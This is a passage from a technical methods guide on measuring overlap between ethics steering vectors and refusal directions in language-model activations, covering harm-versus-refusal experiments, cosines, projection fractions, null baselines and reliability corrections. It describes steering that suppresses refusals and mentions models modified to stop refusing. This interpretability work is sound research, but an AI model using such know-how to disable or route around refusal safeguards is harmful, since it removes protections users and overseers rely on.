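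The choice of contrasting requests may be part of the reason. Zhao and colleagues built both of their directions mainly from refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, changing only the token they read from. Reblitz-Richardson defines his refusal direction by what the model does, but he also contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones. Reading at the decision token strengthens the refusal part of such a direction but may not remove the harm part. Combining the decision token with the ALTSTEER contrast addresses both.

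### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues steered models with both the harm direction and the refusal direction to test what each does, which clusters and correlations can't show. Each could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harm direction made the model refuse up to 94% of them, and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harm direction had a much weaker effect in Llama 2 and Qwen2. The Llama 3 result matters for tests of ethics vectors because it means a vector can cause refusals by making a request seem harmful, even if it has little in common with the refusal direction.

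To tell the harm and refusal directions apart, Zhao and colleagues used a task in which perceiving harm and refusing should lead to different answers. They put the user's request into a prompt that ended by asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights", an unsteered model should answer "No". A vector that makes the request seem harmful should change the answer to "Certainly", while one that only makes the model produce words of refusal should leave it as "No".

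In Qwen2, steering harmless requests along the harm direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", whereas steering along the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, steering against the harm direction changed the answer to "No", but steering against the refusal direction did not. Zhao and colleagues saw similar results with Llama 3 and with other wordings of the question. They conclude that the harm direction changes the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction mostly carries surface signals of refusal.

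In response to the authors' summary on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called jamies pointed out that answering "No" to a question is not the same as refusing. A model that refused would decline to say whether the request could cause harm. If the refusal direction only produced "No", jamies argued, it had failed to cause a refusal, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal at all. The authors replied that "refusal" was a functional label. In their view, the direction makes the model express refusal in words that depend on the context. When jamies asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "No" or "Certainly", the authors expected the model to sometimes decline and sometimes say something close to "No".

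The objection weakens the refusal result more than the harm result. Steering harmless requests toward refusal left the answer at "No", but "No" was already correct, so a vector with no effect would have done the same. The refusal direction did have some effect, since steering harmless requests away from refusal tended to produce "Certainly". The harm result doesn't depend on what "No" means, because a vector that only promoted refusal would not turn "No" into "Certainly".

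If the refusal direction promotes negative words in general, as the reply suggests, then an ethics vector such as a judgment direction whose disapproving verdicts all begin with "No" could overlap with it for that reason alone.

The two interventions also differed in more than direction. Zhao and colleagues applied the harm direction only to the tokens before the question about harm, but they applied the refusal direction to every token, including the template, because it had almost no effect otherwise. This fits their view that refusal forms late. They tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the harm and refusal directions can have different effects, but not strong evidence that they do in every model.

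### The angle between harm and refusal

If the harm and refusal directions differ, the angle between them is a useful baseline, because it is the angle an ethics vector would make with refusal if it consisted entirely of harm. Zhao and colleagues report an average cosine of around 0.1 in Llama 2, or about 84°. Reblitz-Richardson reports 0.16, or about 81°, with a harm direction built from pairs of similarly worded harmful and harmless requests.

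The angle is smaller in Llorente-Saguer (2026), *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, which covers four instruction-tuned models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. He computed the harm direction from the largest value of each residual stream entry across the request's tokens, and the refusal direction from the last template token. The angle between them averaged 72.6° at the layers best suited to the harm direction and 74.9° at those best suited to the refusal direction. The angle for individual models ranged from 63.3° in Gemma-3-1B to 84.7° in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

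The 72.6° angle between the directions corresponds to a cosine of about 0.30, although he describes them as near-orthogonal. An ethics vector with a cosine of 0.30 with refusal in one of these models might therefore be purely a harm direction. In Gemma, the equivalent cosine is 0.45.

The labels "harm" and "refusal" need some care because Llorente-Saguer built both directions from the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, so the angle between them measures the effect of reading the activations in two ways. Each direction also detected harm in activations read the other way, ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one at least 91% of the time. He says the measurements can't determine whether the directions are two views of one feature or two separate features.

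Versions of the models that other people had modified to stop refusing provide better evidence that harm and refusal are two features. Harm was as easy to detect from the request's tokens in these versions as in the originals, with accuracy differing by no more than 0.003. So the harm signal at those tokens doesn't depend on the model being able to refuse.

### Differences in phrasing

Harmful and harmless datasets also differ in ways that have nothing to do with harm or refusal. Llorente-Saguer noticed that every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop, compared with about one in a thousand Alpaca prompts, so punctuation alone could be used to separate the two datasets almost perfectly. He removed this punctuation before building his directions.

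Differences in phrasing are harder to remove. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on the last-token activations of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models to separate malicious from benign prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on prompts from the same datasets. The researchers then had an AI model replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts with something innocent while keeping the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still labeled 63 to 92% of these harmless prompts malicious. When the researchers also had the harmless prompts paraphrased, the classifiers labeled 83 to 100% of them correctly. The classifiers had evidently learned the typical phrasing of a malicious prompt. They were not difference-in-means directions, but subtracting averages over the same datasets would keep the same differences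 in phrasing.

A 2026 post on LessWrong goes further and argues that the refusal direction is mostly about grammar. Its author used 15 pairs of phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", to build a direction in nine models, from DistilGPT-2, with 82 million parameters, to Llama-3.1-8B. The author then wrote 20 sets of four short texts. Each set had a harmful and a neutral command, such as to write a tutorial on making a bomb or a candle, and a harmful and a neutral statement on the same subjects.

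The measure of each factor's influence was partial eta squared:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

SS_factor is the variation in the texts' positions that the factor accounts for, and SS_error is the variation left after accounting for both factors and their combination. The average score was 0.638 for grammar (whether the text was a command or a statement) and 0.083 for harm (whether it was harmful). Grammar had a significant effect in all nine models and harm in five. In 77% of comparisons, the neutral text was further along the direction than the harmful one.

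These numbers don't carry over directly to the standard refusal direction. The direction tested came from stock phrases of refusal and compliance instead of requests, and from activations averaged over all tokens instead of read at the decision token. It was the main axis of variation among the phrase differences, not a difference in means. Some of the models were base models that hardly refuse anything. Turning a command into a statement also changes much more of the text than swapping "bomb" for "candle", so a random direction might also respond more to grammar than to harm.

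The result is still a good reason to keep grammar constant. The standard contrast uses requests on both sides, which removes most of the difference between commands and statements. But if an ethics vector contrasts commands to behave well with neutral descriptions, it could overlap with any direction that tracks grammar.

### A checklist

Before comparing a refusal direction with an ethics vector, a researcher should settle four things:

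- Contrast: Sort requests by what the model did with them, and subtract answered from refused ones within the same category of harm and at similar levels of seriousness. Build a separate harm direction from requests that the model answered, and report the ethics vector's overlap with both. The usual harmful-minus-harmless direction is still worth including for comparison with earlier work.
- Token position: Read refusal at the decision token and harm at the last token of the instruction. Building each direction at both positions as well shows how much of the difference between them comes from the contrast and how much from the token.
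- Layer: Use the same layer for all the directions, and choose it before looking at the ethics vector, because the cosine between harm and refusal changes with depth, as *HARC* (2026) shows for Llama-3.1-8B.
- Matched phrasing: Keep punctuation, length, grammar and opening words as similar as possible on both sides. Then test the refusal direction on harmless rewrites of the refused requests. If the model answers the rewrites but they score as high as the originals, the direction is tracking phrasing.

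## Computing the shared part: cosines, projections and a worked example

Computing the overlap between an ethics vector and a refusal direction takes a few lines of code. Choosing what to compute is harder, because "overlap" can refer to several different numbers, and one can be low while another is high. The three-number toy model from the cashier example shows how they differ. Its ethics vector was v = (0, 3, 4), or (0, 0.6, 0.8) at length 1. Suppose its refusal direction is r = (0.8, 0, 0.6), which already has length 1.

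### Cosine and squared share

The cosine between the two is

$$\cos(v, r) = \frac{v \cdot r}{\|v\|\,\|r\|}$$

where the double bars stand for length. In the toy model this is (0 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 + 4 × 0.6) / (5 × 1) = 0.48, an angle of about 61°.

The cosine is also the length of the part of the rescaled ethics vector that lies along the refusal direction. That part is 0.48 × (0.8, 0, 0.6) = (0.384, 0, 0.288). Subtracting it leaves (-0.384, 0.6, 0.512), which is perpendicular to the refusal direction and has a length of 0.88. Calling 48% of the vector refusal would be misleading, because the two lengths add up to more than 1. Their squares do add up to 1, by Pythagoras's theorem, so the squared cosine is the better figure to quote as a percentage. Here it is 0.48², or 23%. Squaring makes small overlaps look much smaller, so a cosine of 0.3 becomes 9% and a cosine of 0.1 becomes 1%.

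### Projection fraction

A researcher with several moral directions may want to know how much of the refusal direction lies in their span. Suppose the toy model has a second moral direction, (0, 1, 0). Together with (0, 0.6, 0.8), it spans the plane of vectors whose first number is zero. The part of r in that plane is (0, 0, 0.6), so the projection fraction is 0.6 and the squared share is 36%.

In a real model nobody can read the answer off like this. The general formula is

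$$f = \sqrt{\sum_i (u_i \cdot r)^2}$$

where the vectors u_i span the moral subspace, have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The two moral directions in the example aren't perpendicular, since their cosine is 0.6. To fix this, the researcher keeps (0, 0.6, 0.8) and removes from (0, 1, 0) the part that lies along it. That leaves (0, 0.64, -0.48), or (0, 0.8, -0.6) at length 1. Refusal's cosines with the corrected pair are 0.48 and -0.36, and the formula gives √(0.2304 + 0.1296) = 0.6, as it should.

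Skipping the correction gives a wrong answer without any warning. Refusal's cosines with the original moral directions are 0.48 and 0, which would give a fraction of 0.48. Replacing the second direction with (0, 0, 1) would leave the plane unchanged, but the shortcut would then give 0.77. Real moral directions usually overlap, so Reblitz-Richardson makes his perpendicular to each other before measuring anything against them.

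Confusing a length with a squared share also affects a result from Reblitz-Richardson. He reports that the harm direction has a projection fraction of 0.18 on the moral subspace in GPT-OSS-20B and 0.11 in two smaller reasoning models, and concludes that about 85% of it lies outside, which is roughly what subtracting the fractions from 1 gives. But the chance level he compares them with is a length, so the fractions must be lengths too. Squaring them gives shares of only about 3% and 1% inside the subspace, so at least 97% lies outside, and his 85% understates his point.

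### How one figure limits the other

The share of the ethics vector that lies along refusal can differ from the share of refusal that lies inside the moral subspace. In the toy model the first is 23% and the second is 36%, but the gap can be much larger. For example, the vector (0, 1, 0) lies in the moral plane but is perpendicular to refusal, so its squared share is zero. A high projection fraction therefore doesn't show that any particular ethics vector contains refusal.

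A low projection fraction is more informative. To see why, split the refusal direction into p, the part inside the moral subspace, and q, the part outside it, which is perpendicular to every vector in the subspace. For any vector v of length 1 in the subspace,

$$v \cdot r = v \cdot p + v \cdot q = v \cdot p = \|p\| \cos(v, p)$$

A cosine is never larger than 1 or smaller than -1, so v's cosine with refusal can't exceed the length of p in either direction. It reaches that limit when v points along p or directly against it. The length of p is the projection fraction, so:

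$$f = \max_{v \,\in\, \text{moral subspace}} |\cos(v, r)|$$

In the toy model, p is (0, 0, 0.6), so the moral vector closest to the refusal direction is (0, 0, 1), and the cosine between them is 0.6.

Reblitz-Richardson, whose measurements a later section covers, found a projection fraction of 0.14 in OLMo-3-7B and 0.52 during GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. The squared share of any ethics vector in the moral subspace is therefore at most 0.14², or about 2%, in the first case and about 27% in the second. Most vectors fall well below the cap. A vector picked at random from a k-dimensional subspace has an expected squared share of f²/k, where f is the projection fraction. For these three-dimensional subspaces, that is 0.7% and 9%.

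The cap applies only to vectors that lie entirely inside the subspace. An ethics vector that contrasts good with bad deeds needn't lie inside a subspace built from moral and neutral stories. If its own projection fraction on the moral subspace is a, the limit becomes

$$|\cos(v, r)| \le a f + \sqrt{1 - a^2}\,\sqrt{1 - f^2}$$

as long as a is at least f. With a = 0.9 and f = 0.14, this comes to 0.56. So an ethics vector could have 81% of its squared length inside the moral subspace and still have a squared share of up to 31% with refusal, because the remaining 19% could point almost straight along it. Anyone who plans to steer with a particular vector should compute that vector's own cosine.

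Adding directions to the moral subspace can raise refusal's projection fraction but never lower it, so fractions for subspaces with different numbers of dimensions are not directly comparable.

### Principal angles between two subspaces

Refusal sometimes needs its own subspace, as it did when Wang, Miehling and colleagues tested an instruction to decline everything. To compare two subspaces, a researcher finds the pair of vectors, one from each subspace, with the smallest angle between them, then the closest pair perpendicular to those, and so on. The angles between the paired vectors are called the principal angles.

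Suppose the toy model's refusal subspace is spanned by r and (0, 1, 0), which are already perpendicular. Taking (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as the basis of the moral plane, the dot products between the two bases are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

with a row for each moral vector and a column for each refusal vector. The cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of this matrix, which measure how much it stretches vectors along its main axes. Because the matrix has only one nonzero entry in each row and column, its singular values are simply 1 and 0.6, so the angles are 0° and 53°. The 0° angle comes from the line that the planes share. Two planes through the origin always share a line in three dimensions, but they needn't in a real model.

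With a single refusal direction, there is only one principal angle, and its cosine is the projection fraction. With several refusal directions, the largest principal-angle cosine is the highest cosine similarity possible between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other.

Researchers often report an average instead, but they calculate it in different ways. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) averages the cosines to compare the subspaces that Llama-3.1-8B uses for calculations with months, weekdays and hours. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) averages the squared cosines. In the toy model, the first method gives 0.8 and the second 0.68. Neither average gives the cap, and a low average over many dimensions can hide one direction that the subspaces share completely.

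### Why a small cosine can still cause refusals

A squared share of 2% sounds too small to matter. But it describes the composition of the vector, whereas a model's behavior depends on how far the vector moves the activations. If a researcher adds a vector v of length 1 at strength α, the activation's position along refusal changes from r · h to

$$r \cdot (h + \alpha v) = r \cdot h + \alpha \cos(v, r)$$

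The push toward refusal is the steering strength times the cosine. Its size should be judged against the gap, the distance along r between the average refused request and the average answered one. When r is built by difference in means, the gap is the length of the vector before rescaling, as Arditi and colleagues point out. They induced refusals by adding that vector at its original length, a push of exactly one gap.

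Take an invented case with a strength of 10, a cosine of 0.14 and a gap of 2.8. The push is 10 × 0.14 = 1.4, which is half the gap. Other cosines at the same invented strength and gap give:

| Cosine with refusal | Squared share | Push | Push as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04% | 0.2 | 7% |
| 0.14 | 2% | 1.4 | 50% |
| 0.28 | 8% | 2.8 | 100% |
| 0.52 | 27% | 5.2 | 186% |

The effect of covering half the gap depends on where each request starts, so the model won't necessarily refuse half of all requests. In the invented example, put the average answered request at 0 and the average refused one at 2.8, and suppose the model refuses anything above the midpoint, 1.4. The landlord's letter to a tenant might start at 0.8, since it involves putting pressure on someone. Adding 1.4, half the gap, moves it to 2.2, so the model refuses. A question about yoga that starts at -0.5 only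 reaches 0.9, so the model answers it. A vector with a small refusal component may therefore affect only borderline requests, and a researcher who tests it on yoga questions would miss the problem.

The best evidence that distance matters comes from *Which Words a Model Fears*, which built its direction by appending either a harm word such as "bomb" or a neutral word such as "garden" to the same prompts. The unit of strength was the average shift that a harm word caused. Adding 1.5 units raised the refusal rate in all eight models tested, by 4 to 39 percentage points, and adding half as much had a smaller effect. Random vectors of the same length and perpendicular to the direction moved the rate by at most 2 points. These units measure the effect of a word, whereas the gap is the difference between refused and answered requests, but the pattern is still what the displacement argument predicts.

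For the same reason, a steering strength means little by itself. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, steered with refusal directions of length 1 and settled on a strength of 100 in Gemma-2-9B but only 2.5 in Llama-3-8B. A strength of 10 would be a modest push in Gemma and probably an overwhelming one in Llama. Some researchers, as in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), multiply the strength by the standard deviation of the activations, which makes models easier to compare, but for refusal, dividing the push by the gap is more direct.

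Joad and colleagues built 11 directions in Gemma-2-9B for different kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of questions too vague to answer. Their cosines with one another were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. Part of the similarity may come from the high steering strengths, at which the model refused almost everything. Most of the directions were also computed against the same harmless prompts, which gives them a common component. Even the nearly perpendicular pairs could raise refusals through a shared direction, because two perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third.

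The push calculated here is only the direct effect at one layer, and later layers may add to it. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that intervening on one refusal direction changed how strongly a perpendicular one appeared elsewhere in the network. So even when the cosine is zero and there is no direct push, there may still be an indirect one.

### Sign, layer and token position

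The sign of the cosine shows whether the ethics vector moves activations toward refusal or away from it. In the invented case, a cosine of -0.14 would move them 1.4 away from refusal, and the model would probably refuse less. The squared share and the projection fraction are the same for a vector and its opposite, so researchers should report the signed cosine as well. They should also state which of the two sets of texts defining the ethics vector they subtracted from the other, because swapping the sets flips the sign.

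Both directions should come from the same layer. The formula works for any two vectors with the same number of entries, so a layer mismatch produces no error. Suppose the toy model's refusal direction is (0.8, 0, 0.6) at layer 12 but (0, 0.8, 0.6) at layer 20. The ethics vector from layer 12 has a cosine of 0.48 with the layer 12 refusal direction and 0.96 with the layer 20 one. If a researcher adds the ethics vector at layer 12, only 0.48 describes its push along the refusal direction there, because the layers in between can change the vector before it reaches layer 20. For comparisons between models, relative depth matters more than the layer number. Reblitz-Richardson reads his four models at the halfway point: layer 16 of 32 in OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1, layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5 and layer 12 of 24 in GPT-OSS.

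Token position is harder to match, because researchers usually read moral content from the text and refusal from the decision token. Activations at the decision token vary along far fewer dimensions than those in the text, so directions from the two places may overlap little whatever they represent. Reblitz-Richardson calls a lack of overlap between them "architecturally favored, not a discovered surprise". A low cosine across positions is therefore weak evidence that refusal does not depend on moral content.

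Moving the moral directions to the decision token doesn't solve this. Reblitz-Richardson found that in OLMo-3, moral directions read at that token overlap with one another less than random directions do, so a low projection fraction would mean nothing. He considers it valid to take a single cosine between the directions for two decisions read at that token, such as refusal and moral judgment.

The mismatch does not, however, affect predictions of how far steering moves the activation toward refusal. If a researcher adds the ethics vector at every token, the activation at the decision token moves toward refusal by the strength times the cosine, wherever the vector came from. If they add it only at the request's tokens, the activation at the decision token does not move at that layer. Any change in refusal then has to come through later layers, where attention heads carry information from the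 request to the decision token.

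## Checking the figure against chance and against known moral directions

A cosine of 0.15 is twelve times the chance level by one standard but well within the range of random directions by another. A low cosine also means little if directions that really are moral have low cosines too.

### Chance in 4,096 dimensions

The simplest baseline treats every direction in the residual stream as equally likely. The cosine between two random directions then averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is

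$$\mathbb{E}\,|\cos| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

This comes to 0.012 for the 4,096 dimensions of OLMo-3-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. The corresponding projection fraction on a k-dimensional subspace is about √(k/d), or 0.027 for three dimensions.

Researchers often compare a cosine only with what random directions would give. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), for example, counts any cosine above 0.05 as more than three standard deviations from chance. That is true for the largest models it covers, which have 4,096 dimensions, but at 2,560 dimensions 0.05 is only about 2.5 standard deviations. More importantly, the calculation assumes that a model's directions are equally likely to point anywhere, and they aren't. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses a similar threshold but also reports that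 two random text activations from the middle layers of one model, UniAR, have an average cosine of 0.75. Taking a difference in means removes some of this similarity, because whatever all the activations share cancels out. But activations also vary around their average much more in some directions than in others, and the subtraction doesn't correct for that.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) show in *SteerCheck* how much the choice of baseline matters. They built a steering vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B and measured its cosines with 320 random directions of each of three kinds. The cosines had a standard deviation of 0.014 for directions drawn from the whole space and 0.34 for directions drawn from the eight dimensions in which activations varied most. For the third kind, they rebuilt the vector from the same text pairs after randomly swapping which text in each pair counted as positive,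 and the standard deviation was 0.58. A cosine of 0.3 would be 21 standard deviations from zero by the first baseline and less than one by the other two.

Using more pairs wouldn't have narrowed the last figure much. As the number of pairs grows, random swapping makes the rebuilt vector shorter, but its component along the original vector shrinks at the same rate, so the cosine between the two vectors still varies about as much.

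### The calibration ladder

Reblitz-Richardson's methods note of September 2026, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, places each measured overlap on a ladder with four reference values. For OLMo-3-7B, with the moral subspace read from the text at layer 16, the ladder looks like this:

| Rung | Projection fraction | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Chance floor | 0.03 | The overlap is no more than arbitrary directions would have |
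| Covariance-matched null, 95th percentile | 0.26 | The overlap comes only from where activations vary most |
| Measured value (refusal direction) | 0.14 | |
| Persona direction | 0.51 | The overlap is no more than a direction for the speaker's voice would have |
| Moral-family band | 0.52 to 0.64 | A low score comes from a test too weak to detect moral content |

The covariance-matched null replaces arbitrary directions with random ones that have the same spread as the model's activations. A researcher can generate them by recording activations h₁ to hₙ at the relevant layer and position, subtracting their average, and adding up the results with random weights:

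$$g = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i \,(h_i - \bar{h})$$

Each weight ε comes from a standard normal distribution. Every g is a random mixture of real deviations from the average, so it tends to point in directions along which activations vary a lot. Projecting many such directions onto the moral subspace gives a median and a 95th percentile for chance overlap. Reblitz-Richardson counts an overlap as real only if it exceeds the 95th percentile by at least 0.05, a margin he fixed before taking any measurements.

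In OLMo-3 the null is about ten times the chance floor, so an overlap must be large to exceed it, and a score below it is only weak evidence that there is no overlap. A direction that scores 0.2 might still have a small moral component, even though a random direction could have scored as much.

The moral-family band is the positive control. To compute it, Reblitz-Richardson projected each of his three moral-content directions onto the span of the other two. The scores were 0.52 for Moral Stories, 0.56 for ETHICS and 0.64 for the fables, so directions built from moral content score far above the null at this position. The comparison slightly favors a higher score for refusal, because refusal is projected onto three dimensions and each held-out moral direction onto only two.

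With only three directions, the edges of the band are uncertain. In the base model, the lower edge was 0.537, but the 95% confidence interval from resampling the texts ran from 0.47 to 0.53, entirely below that estimate. The lower edge is the smallest of three noisy numbers, and resampling adds noise, which tends to make the smallest one smaller.

The persona direction separates text in the assistant's voice from text in a neutral voice. Reblitz-Richardson calls it "moral-adjacent" and doesn't use it as a nonmoral control because it scores almost as high as the moral directions. But in the same model, its average absolute cosine with his directions for the moral foundations is only 0.085, so the three-dimensional subspace might contain something about voice or narration that has little to do with morality.

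A high score on the ladder doesn't show that a direction shares moral content with the subspace, because the ladder has no clearly non-moral direction that also projects strongly onto the subspace. A direction for emotional intensity would be a good candidate, since moral texts tend to be more emotional than their neutral counterparts.

### When one dimension dominates

The chance baseline fails in some models because a few dimensions take far larger values than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a value of about 2,600 in Llama 2 7B at a layer where the median was 0.2. Such values occurred in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They barely changed from text to text and remained after chat training.

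Since the huge values occur only at certain tokens, a sample that mixes those tokens with others will have enormous variance in those dimensions. Punctuation alone could put an outlier into a refusal direction. If nearly all the prompts on one side of the contrast end in a full stop and those on the other side don't, a difference in means at the last instruction token in Llama 2 might consist largely of these two dimensions.

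In Reblitz-Richardson's samples, one dimension held 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and one held 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. The largest in OLMo-3 held 1.4%. He summarizes the unevenness with the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the activations really use:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here the λs are the variances along the main axes of the activations (the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix). Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, and variances of 98, 1 and 1 give 1.04. The ratio was 43 in OLMo-3, 1.5 in Llama and 1.0 in Qwen. It can be close to 1 even when no single dimension holds all the variance, because outlier dimensions that rise and fall together vary along a single axis.

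When one axis holds most of the variance, random directions drawn with that same variance nearly all line up with it. If the axis holds 80% of the variance, two typical draws have a cosine of about 0.8 or -0.8. The 95th percentile for pairs of random directions was 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama, so almost any measured cosine would be within the range expected by chance. Real directions also line up with the dominant axis. Two of the moral directions in Qwen had an absolute cosine of 0.90, although the model may well represent them separately.

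Suppose a toy model has three dimensions with standard deviations of 100, 1 and 1, and a researcher averages over 128 texts on each side of a contrast. In the first dimension, the two averages will typically differ by about 12.5 by chance. The ethics vector might then be (12.5, 0.6, 0) and the refusal direction (12.5, 0, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.997, entirely because of noise in the first dimension.

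The remedy is to standardize each dimension, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{h_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The μs cancel in a difference in means, so standardizing only divides each entry of the vector by that dimension's standard deviation. The toy vectors become (0.125, 0.6, 0) and (0.125, 0, 0.8), and their cosine falls to 0.03.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) argued in *All Bark and No Bite* that a few dimensions can dominate cosine similarity in older models such as GPT-2 and XLNet. In the upper layers of XLNet, a single dimension contributed over 99% of the average cosine between random words, yet removing it hardly changed the model's predictions. Of the corrections they tried, standardizing most reliably brought cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity. Subtracting the mean was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet,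 where the outlier dimensions also had very high variance.

Reblitz-Richardson calculated the means and standard deviations from activations in the same format and at the same position, leaving out the tokens with the massive values. Standardizing raised the participation ratio to 39 in Qwen, 89 in Llama and 94 in OLMo-3. To check that standardizing doesn't itself create results, he applied it to OLMo-3, which doesn't need it, and reached the same conclusion with and without it. But standardizing changes Qwen's activations much more, so it could still distort results there.

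A second check is to remove every dimension that holds more than 5% of the variance, instead of rescaling all of them. The two methods gave conflicting results for the refusal direction in Qwen. After standardizing, its projection fraction was 0.20, above the control directions' 0.10. After removing the high-variance dimensions, it was 0.21, below the controls' 0.45 to 0.55. The results for Llama conflicted in the same way. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no correction to the null can fix a measurement like this, and that the researcher should change the prompt format or the token position.

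Standardizing can also erase a real signal if moral content lies along a high-variance axis, and it changes what the cosine measures. How far steering moves activations along the refusal direction depends on the raw cosine, so a researcher who plans to steer needs both the raw and the standardized cosine.

It is safer to compute the largest dimension's share of the variance in the sample that produced the directions than to judge from a model's name whether it has the problem. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activation values of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but no more than 40 in Llama-3-8B, where Sun and colleagues had found massive activations. The two studies probably sampled different tokens.

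### When the position is too narrow

At the decision token, the problem is instead that the activations vary along few directions, even though the largest dimension in OLMo-3 holds only 0.2% of the variance there. The participation ratio is 14.7 in OLMo-3, 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B (9.4 before standardizing). When Reblitz-Richardson averaged over the tokens of the text, the ratio in OLMo-3 was about 40.

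In such a narrow space, random directions overlap a great deal. A random direction's typical projection fraction on a three-dimensional subspace is roughly √(3/PR), which is 0.45 for OLMo-3's decision token instead of 0.027. The measured null's 95th percentile was 0.557, and standardizing lowered it only to 0.52. The known moral directions, rebuilt at this token and held out in turn, scored 0.40 to 0.47, about the same as a typical random direction.

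If a test doesn't distinguish known moral directions from random ones, a low score on it isn't evidence that another direction lacks moral content. At this token, the moral directions score barely above 0.3, so a refusal score of 0.3 would not show that refusal has little to do with morality. Patching experiments are needed to determine whether moral content influences the decision, because that is a causal question.

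The gap between the band and the null may be a little exaggerated, because the null of 0.557 seems to apply to a three-dimensional subspace, and each held-out direction had only two dimensions to project onto. Multiplying by √(2/3) lowers the null to about 0.45, which is in the upper part of the band. The moral directions still don't exceed it by any useful margin.

Reblitz-Richardson therefore calls the position invalid for projection tests of moral content. He first drew the line at a participation ratio of 30, then dropped the fixed threshold because the ratio depends on how many texts the researcher uses. If the variance is spread evenly over D dimensions, n texts give a ratio of about

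$$\frac{nD}{n + D}$$

so 64 texts would make a space with 100 dimensions look as if it had 39. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, confirm that small samples bias the ratio heavily and offer a corrected estimator.

Reblitz-Richardson now compares the ratio with two references from the same texts: the ratio at content positions, and the ratio after shuffling each dimension's values among the texts. Shuffling preserves each dimension's variance but destroys the correlations between dimensions. At the decision token, the ratio in all four models was only 4 to 8% of the shuffled ratio.

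A low ratio suggests a problem but doesn't prove one. GPT-OSS's decision token is just as narrow as the others, yet its moral directions scored 0.53 against a null of 0.48. The conclusion therefore has to rest on comparing the band with the null. He knows of only this one false alarm because he tested only four models.

The moral directions also fell below the null when Reblitz-Richardson read activations in the middle of a model's written reasoning, both in OLMo-3-Think (0.22 against 0.40) and in GPT-OSS (0.57 against 0.64). At the instruction token in the same runs, they were above the null in OLMo-3-Think (0.40 against 0.15) and GPT-OSS (0.46 against 0.32).

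A cosine between two directions read at the decision token is still valid, but researchers should compare it with the cosines typical at that token. The 95th percentile for random pairs was 0.41 in OLMo-3, 0.42 in Qwen and 0.51 in Llama. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore be unremarkable in all three models, even though the simple formula for 4,096 dimensions puts it 19 standard deviations from zero.

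### Reliability and power

A low cosine can also come from badly estimated directions. An estimate consists of the true direction plus an error, and the errors of two independent estimates have no overlap on average, so they add to the vectors' lengths without adding to what they share. As a result,

$$\cos_{\text{observed}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\rho_v \, \rho_r}$$

where ρ is a direction's reliability, the proportion of its squared length that isn't error. To estimate it, a researcher takes the cosine c between directions built from two random halves of the texts. Each half has only half the texts and so twice the squared error. The Spearman–Brown formula, ρ = 2c/(1 + c), corrects for this.

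Reblitz-Richardson's refusal direction has a reliability of 0.99, so it needs almost no correction for noise. When he compared it with an equally reliable direction from the base model, the correction changed the cosine from 0.155 to 0.156. An ethics vector built from a few dozen texts could be much less reliable. If vectors built from each half of the texts had a cosine of 0.22, the full vector's reliability would be 0.36, and an observed cosine of 0.15 with the refusal direction would imply a true cosine of about 0.25.

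The correction is useless at very low reliability. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026), which correlates measurements of attention heads, treats an effect with a reliability below 0.3 as unresolvable and doesn't accept a small correlation as evidence of no relationship. The correction also fails if the two directions are computed from some of the same texts, because their errors are then correlated.

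Randomly splitting a dataset leaves its quirks in both halves. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) avoided this in a speech model by building emotion directions from separate groups of speakers. The "angry" direction from one group had a cosine of 0.65 with the "angry" direction from the other and 0.60 with "surprise", so the cosine between two different emotions was almost as high as between two estimates of the same one. Using the same voices had produced about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions. An ethics vector could be checked in a similar way by splitting the texts by source or topic.

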